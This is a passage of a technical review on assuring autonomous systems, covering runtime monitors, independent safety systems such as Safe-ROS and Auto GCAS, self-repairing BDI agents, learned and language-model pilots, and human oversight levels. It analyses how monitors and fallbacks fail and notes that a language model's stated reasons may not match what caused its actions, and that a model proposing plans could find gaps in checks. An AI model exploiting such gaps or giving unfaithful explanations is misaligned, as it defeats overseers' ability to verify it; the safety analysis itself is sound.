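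An input unlike anything in the training data has a credibility near 0 and a confidence near 1. It scores about −0.3, so the monitor rejects it. But the rule fails when the chosen label does not fit at all and another label fits perfectly. Credibility and confidence are then both 0, and the monitor accepts the wrong label.

In simulation, the network alone was right 84.05 per cent of the time. With the monitor, which rejected 12.54 per cent of the outputs, the team reports a "recall" of 98.37 per cent. This fits the other figures if it is the share of right answers that the monitor kept, which would mean that about 94.5 per cent of the accepted answers were right, a large improvement. It cannot be the share of accepted answers that were right, because the monitor accepted 87.46 per cent of all answers and only 84.05 per cent were right, so that share could be at most 96.1 per cent. Filtering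 by the network's own certainty worked much worse, rejecting 81 per cent of the outputs.

When the system accepts that a thruster is faulty, it adjusts the others to compensate. In simulations of 20 kinds of fault, the vehicle could not finish any of its runs for eight kinds without this adjustment, and for only two with it. But if the monitor rejects the network's answer, the program assumes that the thrusters are working normally. A real but unfamiliar fault would therefore leave the vehicle with a false belief that nothing is wrong. A more cautious design would treat the thrusters' condition as unknown and, for example, slow the vehicle down.

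Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, combine the outputs of such monitors with information about the weather and known faults to estimate the current risk of an accident. Their main example is a simulated car with two protections, a camera-based driving network and a radar-based emergency brake. The estimated rate of collisions is

    rate of hazards × P(network fails) × P(brake fails)

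Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the protections have no common cause of failure. Hartsell and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using different probabilities for different conditions. In their model, for instance, heavy rain makes the brake less reliable, which raises the estimated risk. Over 600 simulated runs of the car, the estimates correlated strongly with actual collisions. The team also had preliminary results for the underwater vehicle.

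The method assumes that the system knows the current conditions. If a faulty rain sensor indicates dry weather, the system will calculate the risk for a dry road.

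## Independent safety systems that can stop the agent

Engineers can reduce the harm from false beliefs and bad plans by giving a second, simpler system the power to overrule the agent. This safety system only has to recognise that danger is near and respond safely, so engineers can test or formally verify it far more thoroughly than they can the agent.

### Switching before the last safe moment

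The usual arrangement pairs a capable but unproven controller, which runs the machine nearly all the time, with a simple, trusted fallback that can keep the machine safe, for example by braking, but does little else. A monitor switches control to the fallback when the machine's state crosses a threshold. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the "simplex architecture", which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998. Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 and described it as "using simplicity to control complexity".

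Aviation has a voluntary standard for this arrangement, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It requires designers to set two limits. Crossing the inner limit triggers the fallback, and if the aircraft goes on to cross the outer limit, the safety system has failed. The gap between them has to leave enough time for the monitor to detect the problem and switch control, and for the fallback to take effect.

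For a robot heading towards a fixed obstacle, the gap is the robot's stopping distance. Suppose that the robot travels at speed v, that its brakes begin to act t seconds after it reaches the trigger distance, and that it then slows at a constant rate a. It covers v·t before braking and v²/(2a) while braking. The monitor must order a stop as soon as the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

    d ≤ v·t + v²/(2a)

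With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, a robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 metres to stop. At 2 metres per second it needs 2.4 metres. A trigger that stops the robot when it is 5 centimetres from an obstacle prevents a collision only at speeds below about 0.17 metres per second. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second, 0.7 metres is too short even when the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, because the person covers another 1.2 metres while it stops.

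Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the safety system's monitor, switch and fallback need the same level of assurance as the function they protect. If an error in that function could be catastrophic, developers must build all three to the highest level. The advantage is that the strictest demands then apply to a small program instead of a large one, and developers may be able to update the capable controller later with fewer changes to the approval.

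An independent safety system works only where its monitor can detect the problem and its fallback can deal with it. A laser sensor may miss a glass door, for example, and a robot on a wet ramp may detect a wall but be unable to brake in time. Where either could happen, the designer must add another monitor or fallback, or forbid the machine from operating there.

### Safe-ROS and its one-plan agent

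*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies the pattern to the small four-wheeled robot that inspects rooms holding radioactive material. The robot's ordinary navigation software plans paths and sends speed commands to the wheels using the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used collection of software for building robots. The navigation software estimates the robot's position from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. These estimates can be wrong, so the software sometimes produces unsafe movements.

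The team added a safety instrumented function, which Taylor and Benjumea, in *Nuclear Inspection Case Study*, define as a function that achieves and maintains a safe state in hazardous conditions. It had one requirement, that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. The team wrote the function as a GWENDOLEN agent with a single plan:

    +too_close : { True } ← stop_moving, +stopped

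The guard, True, always holds. A stop takes three steps:

1. A Java program reads the lidar scan and gives the agent the percept too_close if the smallest distance is below 5 centimetres.
2. The agent sends a stop message and adds the belief "stopped".
3. An override node, a small Python program between the navigation software and the wheels, receives the message. It normally forwards speed commands unchanged, but after a stop message it replaces them with zero.

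AJPF proved that

    □ (B too_close → ◇ B stopped)

Whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. The team then modelled the override node in Dafny, which the space-debris team also used, and proved three obligations:

- When the node starts, its record shows that nobody has requested a stop.
- When a stop message arrives, the node updates this record to match it.
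- When a speed command arrives, the node outputs zero if the record shows a stop request, and otherwise forwards the command unchanged.

The team tested the system in a simulated nuclear waste store and in a laboratory with cones and barrels. The robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. In the simulation, the navigation software often took the robot too close to walls and objects. They adjusted its settings, but the safety agent still had to intervene several times. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles away from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

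### Whether the robot really stops

The AJPF result has the same weakness as the intruder property for the unmanned aircraft. The agent adds the belief "stopped" itself, so the property would hold even if the motors ignored the command or a programmer deleted stop_moving from the plan. A better property would require the action:

    □ (B too_close → ◇ A stop_moving)

The agent could also take the belief "stopped" from a wheel sensor, so that the belief would count as evidence of a stop.

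The environment model raises a further doubt, because the excerpt printed in the paper randomly supplies the percept "stopped" and nothing else. Unless other code supplies "too_close", the agent never holds that belief during the check, its only plan never runs, and the property is vacuously true. The usual test for vacuous truth would settle this by checking that AJPF fails to prove that the agent never believes it is too close.

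The formula also replaces "immediately" in the requirement with "eventually". Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking the timing separately, as other researchers did for vehicle convoys. Even a short delay matters, because a robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 5 centimetres in a twentieth of a second.

The 5-centimetre threshold may also not match the gap between the robot and an obstacle. The Java program compares the threshold with the smallest range in the scan, which the lidar measures from its own position. If the lidar sits more than 5 centimetres inside the robot's edge, the robot will touch an obstacle before the reading falls below the threshold, unless the function that extracts the smallest range corrects for the difference.

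The proofs about the override node are sound but cover very little, because each condition almost repeats the line of code it describes. They also don't cover the messages, where faults are more likely. If the agent crashes or its connection to ROS drops, no stop message arrives and the node keeps forwarding commands. A more cautious design would require a regular "all clear" message and stop the robot whenever one was late.

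In the Dafny model, a stop message only changes the node's record. The node does not send a zero speed until the next command arrives from the navigation software, so the safety system depends on the software it is meant to overrule. If that software froze just after ordering the robot forward, the node would have no command to replace, and the robot might continue until some other protection stopped it.

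The laboratory tests resolve some of these doubts because they show real wheels stopping, but the account of them doesn't give speeds, stopping distances or the number of trials. The simulation is also hard to compare with the tests because it used a different room. The University of Manchester's project proposal *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (2026) suggests simulating the laboratory itself for this comparison.

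Benjumea and colleagues call the system a proof of concept. They say that the AJPF proof does not account for errors in perception, delayed messages or faulty motors, and that they have not established the safety of the whole system. They plan to inject faults in future tests. Licensees or regulators would also have to accept the verification tools before anyone could use the system on a nuclear site.

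### One fault that defeats both systems

A second system adds the most protection when it fails for different reasons from the first. A shared cause of failure removes much of that protection. If the navigation software and the safety system each fail once in 1,000 encounters, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same encounter about once in a million. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a lidar that they share, both fail together about once in 10,000 encounters.

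The safety agent and the navigation software in Safe-ROS share a lidar, a computer and the robot's wheels, so neither can detect a drum that the lidar misses. The operating system and container software they run on also lack safety certification. The two systems do differ somewhat, since the safety agent runs in Java outside ROS and the navigation software uses Python and C++. This helps against a programming error in one of them, but not against a broken sensor.

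Taylor and Benjumea, citing guidance from the UK's nuclear regulator, state that safety systems must be physically separate and independent, with enough redundancy to stay reliable. Benjumea and colleagues accept this as the goal for a final version, in which the safety system would ideally have its own processor and sensors. They say the current one shares a lidar and computer with the rest of the robot because resources were limited. A bumper switch wired to cut the motor power would work without the lidar or the computer, but the robot would have to move slowly enough to stop after first contact.

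### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

This pattern has its best track record in fighter aircraft. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 when it is about to fly into the ground. ASTM uses this type of system as a worked example, with the pilot as the "unassured function". Even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness.

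Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system combines the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict a collision. At the last instant it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. A simplified calculation shows how much height this takes. If the aircraft dives at speed v and angle γ, and needs t seconds to roll level, it loses roughly

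    h = v·t·sin γ + v²(1 − cos γ)/(4g)

The first term is the height lost before the pull-up, and the second is the height lost during it. The divisor is 4g because gravity cancels about 1g of the 5g pull-up. At 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, with one second to roll, the aircraft loses about 125 + 213 = 338 metres, so the system has to act before the aircraft is that close to the ground.

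Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft level and started a climb, and the student recovered in time to pull up harder. According to Edwards AFB, the Air Force's flight-test base, two people killed when their jet flew into the ground in 2001 could have survived if the jet had carried the system.

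Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, says an automatic recovery system can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths. The system's saves in real emergencies are not enough to confirm that figure. Even if it had faced only 12 emergencies and succeeded in all of them, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its failure rate is at most about 22 per cent. Flight tests in 2010 added more than 2,000 automatic recoveries, but under conditions the testers chose.

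The system has an advantage that Safe-ROS lacks, because one event is unlikely to disable both the pilot and the monitor. A pilot's loss of consciousness does not affect the aircraft's navigation or terrain map. Replacing the pilot with software could remove this advantage. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reports on jets that AI agents can fly. If such an agent relied on the same position estimate as the collision monitor, one error could mislead both, although in piloted flights a person could still take over.

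Fitting the automatic ground collision avoidance system to more aircraft takes time, because the flight-control software must be changed to let the system take control. After an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan pressed the US Air Force to speed up the work. The United States released new software for joint testing in July, according to Liberty Times' *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026).

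### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that triggers early has more time to prevent an accident, but it also interrupts more often when nothing is wrong. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their aims, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The system may act only if there is reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, a 2025 analysis of such systems, adds that the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft's structure or make the aircraft uncontrollable.

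This ranking makes sense for fighter pilots, who often fly low on purpose. An unexpected 5 g pull could spoil a mission or cause an accident. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended partly on whether it avoided needless activations and flew the recovery as they would have. Engineers have since adjusted the predictions and altitude margins to protect more flights with fewer false alarms, according to Edwards AFB's *Keeping the warfighter safe*.

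Pilots also wanted the authority to override the system at any time. The test team first allowed this, but changed its mind after extensive testing. NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, reports that a 0.3-second override could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. In the dive above, a 0.3-second delay alone would lose about 120 feet, and a pilot who pushed the wrong way would lose more by steepening the dive. A system that acts only at the last safe moment leaves almost no time for anyone to question its decision.

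On the inspection robot, the same conflict limits the trigger distance. The monitor uses the smallest range in the scan, whatever its direction. Raising the threshold from 5 to 70 centimetres to allow for a speed of 1 metre per second would prevent a robot with a central lidar from passing through gaps narrower than 1.4 metres. The monitor could instead check only for obstacles in the robot's path, or adjust the threshold to the robot's speed. Either change would reduce false alarms but make the monitor more complicated, and so harder to verify.

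Frequent interventions can also point to a fault in the main controller. ASTM advises designers not to use a safety system to make up for a poorly designed controller, and the Safe-ROS team was right to adjust the navigation software when the safety agent kept stopping the robot. ASTM also warns against rapid switching between the controller and the safety system. One remedy is to set separate thresholds for stopping and resuming, so that a robot that stops 70 centimetres from an obstacle cannot resume until it has a clear metre ahead.

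The paper gives two inconsistent accounts of how a stop ends. In the text, the override node starts forwarding commands again once stop messages cease. In the Dafny model, it waits for a message that cancels the stop, but the Java code printed in the paper never sends one. The first design could let the navigation software drive the robot at the same obstacle again, while the second could leave the robot stranded after a single false alarm in a room that nobody can safely enter.

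### No safe state to fall back on

Braking is a good fallback for a slow robot on a flat floor, but even there it is not always safe. Benjumea and colleagues point out that the robot might stop beside a hazard. Radiation could damage its electronics while it waits. For a robotic arm holding a canister, cutting the power could be the most dangerous response.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by taking control only until the aircraft is climbing clear of the terrain. It then returns control to the pilot, so it still needs someone able to fly. Similarly, if a spacecraft is slowing down to enter orbit around a planet and its safety system shuts off the engine to wait for instructions, the spacecraft may fly past the planet and never return.

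Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS and the radio signal may fail. Its fallback is to retrace its path and land. The monitor must track energy as well as distance. If the drone uses 1 per cent of its battery for every 10 metres and needs another 10 per cent to land, then at 300 metres into the mine it must turn back when the battery reaches 40 per cent. At 30 per cent, it can no longer complete the fallback, even though nothing has yet gone wrong.

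The return flight also requires the drone to know its position and avoid the walls, so a navigation fault that caused the emergency may make the fallback fail too. Designers can provide several fallbacks, such as returning if navigation works and landing on the spot if it does not. ASTM then requires a rule for choosing between them, and suggests that the rule could pick the lowest-risk option. This choice depends on estimates of the drone's condition, so the safety system starts to have the same problems as the agent it oversees.

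Benjumea and colleagues concede that a hardware cut-off could replace their one-plan agent. They chose an agent because they want the safety system to handle responses too complex for a simple cut-off, such as guiding the robot back to a door along a stored route. Engineers would then have to verify much more than a single plan, because the route may be blocked and the robot must know its position to follow it.

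## Agents that change their plans, learn or use language models

An AJPF proof applies only to the program that AJPF checked, so it no longer covers an agent that rewrites one of its plans during a mission. A neural network has no written plans to check. A language model can write down reasons for its actions, but those reasons may not be what caused the actions.

Some software changes its plans but not its program, as Perseverance's onboard planner does when it revises the rover's schedule. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10 per cent. The engineers' tests of the planner still apply, because each new schedule is an output of the program they tested.

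### An agent that repairs its plans

Suppose that a robot patrols four waypoints, and that one of its GWENDOLEN plans is

    +!at(1) : { B at(0) } ← move(0, 1), +!at(2)

The exclamation mark denotes a goal. When a robot at waypoint 0 acquires the goal of being at waypoint 1, it moves there and then adopts the goal of being at waypoint 2. The plan works only if move(0, 1) ends at waypoint 1. If debris blocks the way, the robot will keep following the plan even though it no longer works.

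Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, propose giving the agent a self-model, which records what each action requires and what it should achieve. The entry for this move would be

    { at(0) } move(0, 1) { −at(0), +at(1) }

The robot must start at waypoint 0. After the action, it should no longer believe it is there and should believe it is at waypoint 1. The agent retries the action after a single failure, but after repeated failures it marks the action as "deprecated" and looks for a replacement.

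The algorithm printed in the proposal compares an action's results with its description while the action is still running, so a rover halfway to a waypoint would count as having failed. The version built by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, waits until the action has finished. It works as follows:

1. After each action, the agent logs how its beliefs changed and whether the change matches the description.
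2. The log has a fixed length, so old failures drop out of it. If an action's recent failures reach a threshold, say four, the agent deprecates the action.
3. The agent writes a new description from the logged failures, giving later ones more weight. Suppose that the first two failures left the robot at waypoint 3 and the last two left it where it started. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the totals are 3 and 7, so the agent concludes that the action now achieves nothing.
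4. A planning program searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the original result, using the updated descriptions.
5. The agent inserts this sequence wherever its plans used the failed action.

If all four failures had ended at waypoint 3, and the robot could still drive from there to waypoint 1, the repaired plan would be

    +!at(1) : { B at(0) } ← move(0, 1), move(3, 1), +!at(2)

The first action keeps its old name although it now takes the robot to waypoint 3, so an accident investigator would need the self-model to understand the plan. The repair also relies on the debris staying in place. If someone clears it, the first move will again end at waypoint 1, and the robot will then attempt a move that should start from waypoint 3. The agent will correct the description only after several more mismatches.

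Stringer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated route with five waypoints, varying the chance that each alternative route was available to the robot. The agent found a repair in 3 of 10 runs when that chance was 10 per cent, and in at least 9 of 10 when it was 50 per cent or more.

In larger simulations reported in *Adaptable Beliefs-Desires-Intentions Reasoning*, Stringer (2025) found that on average 55 per cent of agents completed their missions even after every available action had failed. Stringer calls this a 55 per cent "increase" in the thesis's abstract but describes it in the conclusions as the share of agents that finished. The share was 8 per cent on a map of a hallway, where only two actions led to and from the place the robot had to photograph. The method depends on alternative routes because the planner can only combine actions the robot already has.

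### What to check again, and when

A new action description affects only the deductions that engineers draw from the AJPF result, because it is information about the world. Repairing a plan changes the program, so they also have to run AJPF again.

*Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents* (Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher, 2019) requires a repaired plan to achieve at least the old plan's stated result from the same starting conditions, provided that nothing else changes the world in the meantime. This condition does not cover side effects. For example, if the only other route to waypoint 1 crosses a room that the robot must not enter while people are working there, the repaired plan would meet the condition by reaching waypoint 1, even if the robot broke that rule on the way.

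A repair can also disrupt a later step. If the new route leaves a shielding door open and the next action requires it to be shut, the plan will fail at that action. Stringer and colleagues describe this problem in abstract terms and suggest that the planner take the rest of the plan into account.

Cardoso and colleagues assume that the system has an offline period when it can repair its plans and check the changed ones with a model checker. Their example is a Mars rover, which stays still at night to save energy, though a long search on its own computer would use some of that energy. An inspection robot could do the same while it charges, but an aircraft in flight has no such period. Finding a repair took about 0.07 seconds in Stringer's simulations, whereas AJPF took nearly two hours to check one property of the corrected aircraft agent described earlier.

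Researchers have suggested three ways to reduce the delay:

- **Recheck less.** Stringer and colleagues expect that some replacements will not require a check of the whole system, but they leave the exact conditions to future work.
- **Check every possible repair in advance.** AJPF can treat an action as a sequence of unknown actions, up to a certain length, with any outcome. A successful proof would cover every repair of that length. But the search would be very large, and programmers would have to add plans for outcomes that can never occur.
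- **Check a short list in advance.** Stringer suggests verifying repairs for the failures that engineers expect, and letting the agent choose from those where possible.

The short list looks the most practical for a nuclear site, because a regulator could examine every program the robot might run. It would not help with unexpected failures, and handling those is the main reason for wanting an agent that repairs its own plans. There is little evidence for any of the three yet, since Stringer did not evaluate the verification of repaired plans.

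Until someone has rechecked the new program, only evidence that never depended on the plans remains valid. An independent safety system that stops the robot near an obstacle will still do so after a repair, provided the repair cannot alter it.

Learning from failure can be dangerous, because the agent discovers an action's new outcome only by experiencing it. Stringer gives the example of a drone whose faulty rotor makes it lose an extra 10 metres of altitude whenever it performs a certain manoeuvre. With a threshold of four failures, the drone would lose an extra 40 metres before the agent deprecated the manoeuvre. Stringer recommends a controlled stop in such cases. If a sensor breaks, the agent may wrongly learn that a working action achieves nothing.

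### Machine-learned pilots in a test aircraft

The US Air Force and DARPA have tested machine-learned agents in the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to DARPA (2023), EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied different algorithms. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the project made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot.

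Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the agents began with defensive manoeuvres and only later flew head-on at the other aircraft. Safety pilots on board had an independent means of disengaging the AI, but never had to use it during the dogfights. According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, later flew in the X-62A during a simulated engagement. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the 310th Space Wing.

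These flights show that a learned agent can fly demanding manoeuvres under close supervision, but they are weak evidence about how often it would fail. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, and each change made the results of earlier flights less relevant to the new version. Even if all 21 flights had tested one unchanged program and none had needed an intervention, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 13 per cent of flights would need one.

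The safety pilots also had little time to act. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and they were on a collision course, they would have met in just over a second. The precautions therefore depended on the pilots recognising a bad manoeuvre well before the aircraft were that close.

Stronger evidence would require proofs about the learned software. For a neural network that steers a vehicle, Farrell and colleagues describe tools that analyse the network together with a model of the vehicle's motion, so that engineers can prove properties of the vehicle's path. Such a proof covers only one fixed network. If further training changes the network's weights, engineers have to repeat the proof or show that the change does not affect its conclusion.

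A shield can avoid this dependence by blocking unsafe actions before the vehicle carries them out. Farrell and colleagues cite work on shields for reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The shield provably keeps the learner within rules written in temporal logic, both during training and in use.

The proof concerns the shield and its model of the world, so it still holds after the network learns something new, but only if that model is right. If the model assumes a dry floor, for example, the shield may permit a collision on a wet one. Farrell and colleagues list producing correct and useful models as an open challenge for this approach.

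### Two drives on Mars

Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, planned two of Perseverance's drives in December 2025. It ran on Earth, and people checked its plans before the rover received them, so it was not an autonomous agent in the sense used here.

Rover drivers normally set waypoints no more than about 100 metres apart. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the AI chose the waypoints for these drives, using orbital images and slope data. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers first supplied information from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

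Engineers then ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. The simulation tested whether the commands were compatible with the flight software and predicted where the rover would go and what hazards it might meet.

JPL describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners", but Anthropic reports that drivers made minor changes. Where the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples, the drivers, who had ground-level photographs that Claude had not seen, divided it more finely. Caution was sensible there, since the Spirit rover drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

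Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. Its navigation system, AutoNav, can steer around obstacles between waypoints, so a safe drive may be partly due to software that JPL had already tested extensively. Two successes alone would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 78 per cent. For each drive, the simulation and the drivers' review of the route are better evidence of safety.

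The engineers estimate that using Claude in this way could halve route-planning time. Claude had not replaced human planners by October 2026, when JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described AutoNav as driving between waypoints that planners on Earth had selected. The rover had used AutoNav for more than 90 per cent of its total distance.

### Language models that control or propose

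Direct control is harder because the vehicle may keep moving before the model responds. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four general-purpose models on driving a real Toyota Corolla slowly around cones in a car park. The models received camera images and set the steering and speed, and the car could keep moving while they worked out the next command. Each model had up to three attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past halfway.

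The format of the information and the description of the task also affected whether the models would drive or refuse. Developers may therefore need to repeat their tests after changing a few words in the instructions, just as they need to run AJPF again after changing a plan.

Another approach uses a language model only to make a proposal, which conventional software then completes or checks. *OrbitTAMP* (2026) applies this to spacecraft rendezvous. A person types a command in ordinary language, the system turns it into a partly completed mission configuration, and further planning layers fill in the rest, including waypoints and the duration of each manoeuvre. Engineers can therefore test the later layers separately, and one experiment compared ways of choosing waypoints in 1,000 cases without a language model. The test cases came from the same grid of situations as the training data, so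 the results are weaker evidence about situations between the grid points.

Software can enforce limits on a trajectory whatever the language model wrote, but it cannot check whether the configuration matches what the operator meant. If the operator asks for a distance of 50 metres and the model writes 5, later software could correctly calculate an approach to 5 metres. The operator would need to check the configuration before the spacecraft acts on it.

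Engineers could screen a language model's proposals for a BDI agent in a similar way. They would first reject any plan that uses an unknown action or fails to achieve its stated result. They would then add each remaining plan to the program and run AJPF on the safety properties. If a check failed, the agent would keep its old plans. The proof would be as strong as one for a human-written plan, because AJPF's result does not depend on who wrote the plan.

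It would also have the same gaps, such as the intruder property that the aircraft agent could satisfy without sending the command to turn. A language model that keeps proposing plans until one passes may eventually find such a gap, even by accident. Engineers should therefore also examine the plans that pass.

### Why a written reason is weaker evidence than a trace

A BDI agent's trace records the steps that produced its action. For the satellite with a broken thruster, the reasons in the trace would include the belief that the thruster was using line 1, which the plan's guard tests. An engineer can check this by removing the belief and running the program again. The guard will fail, and the agent will not select that plan.

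A language model may write "I turned left to avoid soft sand" before or after it issues a command. The network computes that sentence, like the command, from a very large number of internal values. If the model writes its reasoning first, the text becomes part of its input and can influence the command. But nothing in the design guarantees that the command follows from the text, or that the text includes everything that affected the command. The model might have turned left because similar routes in its training data did so, and still have written a plausible sentence about sand.

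Engineers can test whether the stated reason is connected to the command by changing the reason, or removing the sand from the image, and seeing whether the command changes. This gives evidence only about the cases they try, whereas a plan's guard applies in every case. Written reasoning is still useful for finding mistakes. If a model writes that a boulder field is flat, a reviewer has good grounds to reject the route, but the route still needs checking when the explanation is sound.

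A BDI trace shows which beliefs led to an action, but not whether those beliefs were true. After a plan repair, the trace may also contain misleading action names, such as move(0, 1) for an action that goes to waypoint 3.

### The case for checking outputs one at a time

Written plans cover only the situations programmers anticipated, and plan repair can only recombine known actions. In Stringer's hallway, these methods were rarely enough. A learned system may find a response that nobody wrote down, and users of a rover or an inspection robot may prefer an unproven proposal to no applicable plan.

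Supporters of learned systems can also argue that a route can be checked without understanding how it was produced. The check has to cover only the terrain along that route, whereas a proof about the route planner would have to cover every map it might receive. JPL's engineers, for example, could simulate Claude's commands without first proving anything about Claude.

The argument is strong when the check is good, there is time for it, and the checker does not share the planner's blind spots. If both rely on an orbital image that does not show soft sand, both will miss it. The ground-level photographs were valuable because they gave the drivers information Claude did not have.

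The system also needs a safe action to take when the checker rejects a proposal. A rover can wait for a better route, but an aircraft about to collide with another needs a fallback that its developers verified in advance.

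## Human oversight

The rover drivers who adjusted Claude's route on Mars had ground-level photographs, time to study them and the authority to change the plan. A person overseeing any autonomous agent needs comparable information, time and authority, but in aircraft, satellites and nuclear plants at least one of these is often missing.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

A person can approve each action before the machine takes it, supervise the machine and intervene if something goes wrong, or set its goals and review the results afterwards. The main practical difference is that, if the person does nothing, a machine that needs approval waits while a supervised machine carries on. A distracted supervisor therefore provides no more control than an absent one. A reviewer learns of a mistake after the machine has made it, and can only change what it does in future.

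Operators direct every movement of teleoperated arms, like those on the test rig for Sellafield's waste plant. This gives them even tighter control than they would have if software proposed each grip and waited for their approval.

Pilots of remotely piloted aircraft mostly supervise the autopilot as it holds the course, and they can take over. Webster and colleagues noted that a broken radio link would make autonomy necessary. Software might, for example, keep to the flight plan without human supervision for a few seconds while the link recovers.

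Controllers of deep-space probes mostly set goals and review the results. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on the planets' positions. Controllers therefore see a fault minutes after it happens, and their response takes just as long to arrive.

Approving every action uses up an operator's attention, even though it looks like the safest option. If a waste-sorting arm proposes containers for 200 items per shift and gets one in 1,000 wrong, the operator will see an error about once every five shifts. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, checking every proposal takes 100 minutes of each shift, yet an operator who only glances at the proposals will almost never approve a wrong one.

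In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi of the University of Hong Kong argues that requiring manual approval of every decision would defeat the point of automation and could create new risks. Yi suggests that regulators and operators specify which decisions software may make alone, which a person must confirm, and which software may make in an emergency, with people reviewing them later.

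### How EASA divides authority

The second issue of EASA's concept paper on AI, which is guidance, not law, divides the agency's AI levels by who holds authority. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

| Level | What the AI system does | Authority of the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps to gather and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person to choose an action | Full |
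| 2A | Acts automatically, while the person can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions fairly independently, while the person monitors it and can intervene in every action | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the person can override selected decisions after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | Not applicable |

At Level 2A, for example, a pilot could abandon a landing that the system had decided to continue. At Level 2B, a "virtual co-pilot" could share tasks with a human pilot and renegotiate who does what during the flight. In EASA's example for Level 3A, an operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

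A system's level is fixed and reflects the most it can do, even if it rarely does it. If the AI on a remotely piloted aircraft could complete the flight alone after losing its link, that ability would presumably determine the aircraft's level.

Level 3A relies heavily on the alerts. If the software mistakes a dangerous situation for a normal one, it may raise no alert, and the operator will have no reason to look. Alerts can also coincide. Suppose one operator supervises ten drones, each drone raises an alert every two hours on average, and each alert takes three minutes to handle. The operator is busy for 15 minutes of every hour, so roughly one alert in four arrives while another still needs attention. A storm that affects the whole fleet would be much worse, because many alerts would arrive together.

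### A chain with a time limit

To prevent an accident, a supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The machine then has to respond before the accident becomes unavoidable.

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 160 knots each, and a sensor on one detects the other 20,000 feet away. They are closing at about 540 feet per second, so they will meet in about 37 seconds.

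The remote pilot cannot use all of that time, because the aircraft needs time to move out of the way. If it turns as the aircraft in Webster's simulation did, by 10.6 degrees at 0.83 degrees per second, then at 160 knots it moves about 320 feet sideways during the 13-second turn and about 50 feet more each second after that. It therefore needs about 16 seconds to move 500 feet to the side, which leaves the pilot about 21 seconds. If the alert and the pilot's command each take one second to arrive, about 19 seconds remain.

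That may be enough time for a pilot who is already watching this aircraft, but it leaves much less margin for one who must first work out which aircraft raised the alert and where the other one is. If the sensor detects the intruder at only 10,000 feet, the aircraft will meet in 18.5 seconds. After subtracting the time for the turn and the link delay, the pilot has almost no time to decide, so halving the sensor's range has removed the human from the decision even though the override still works.

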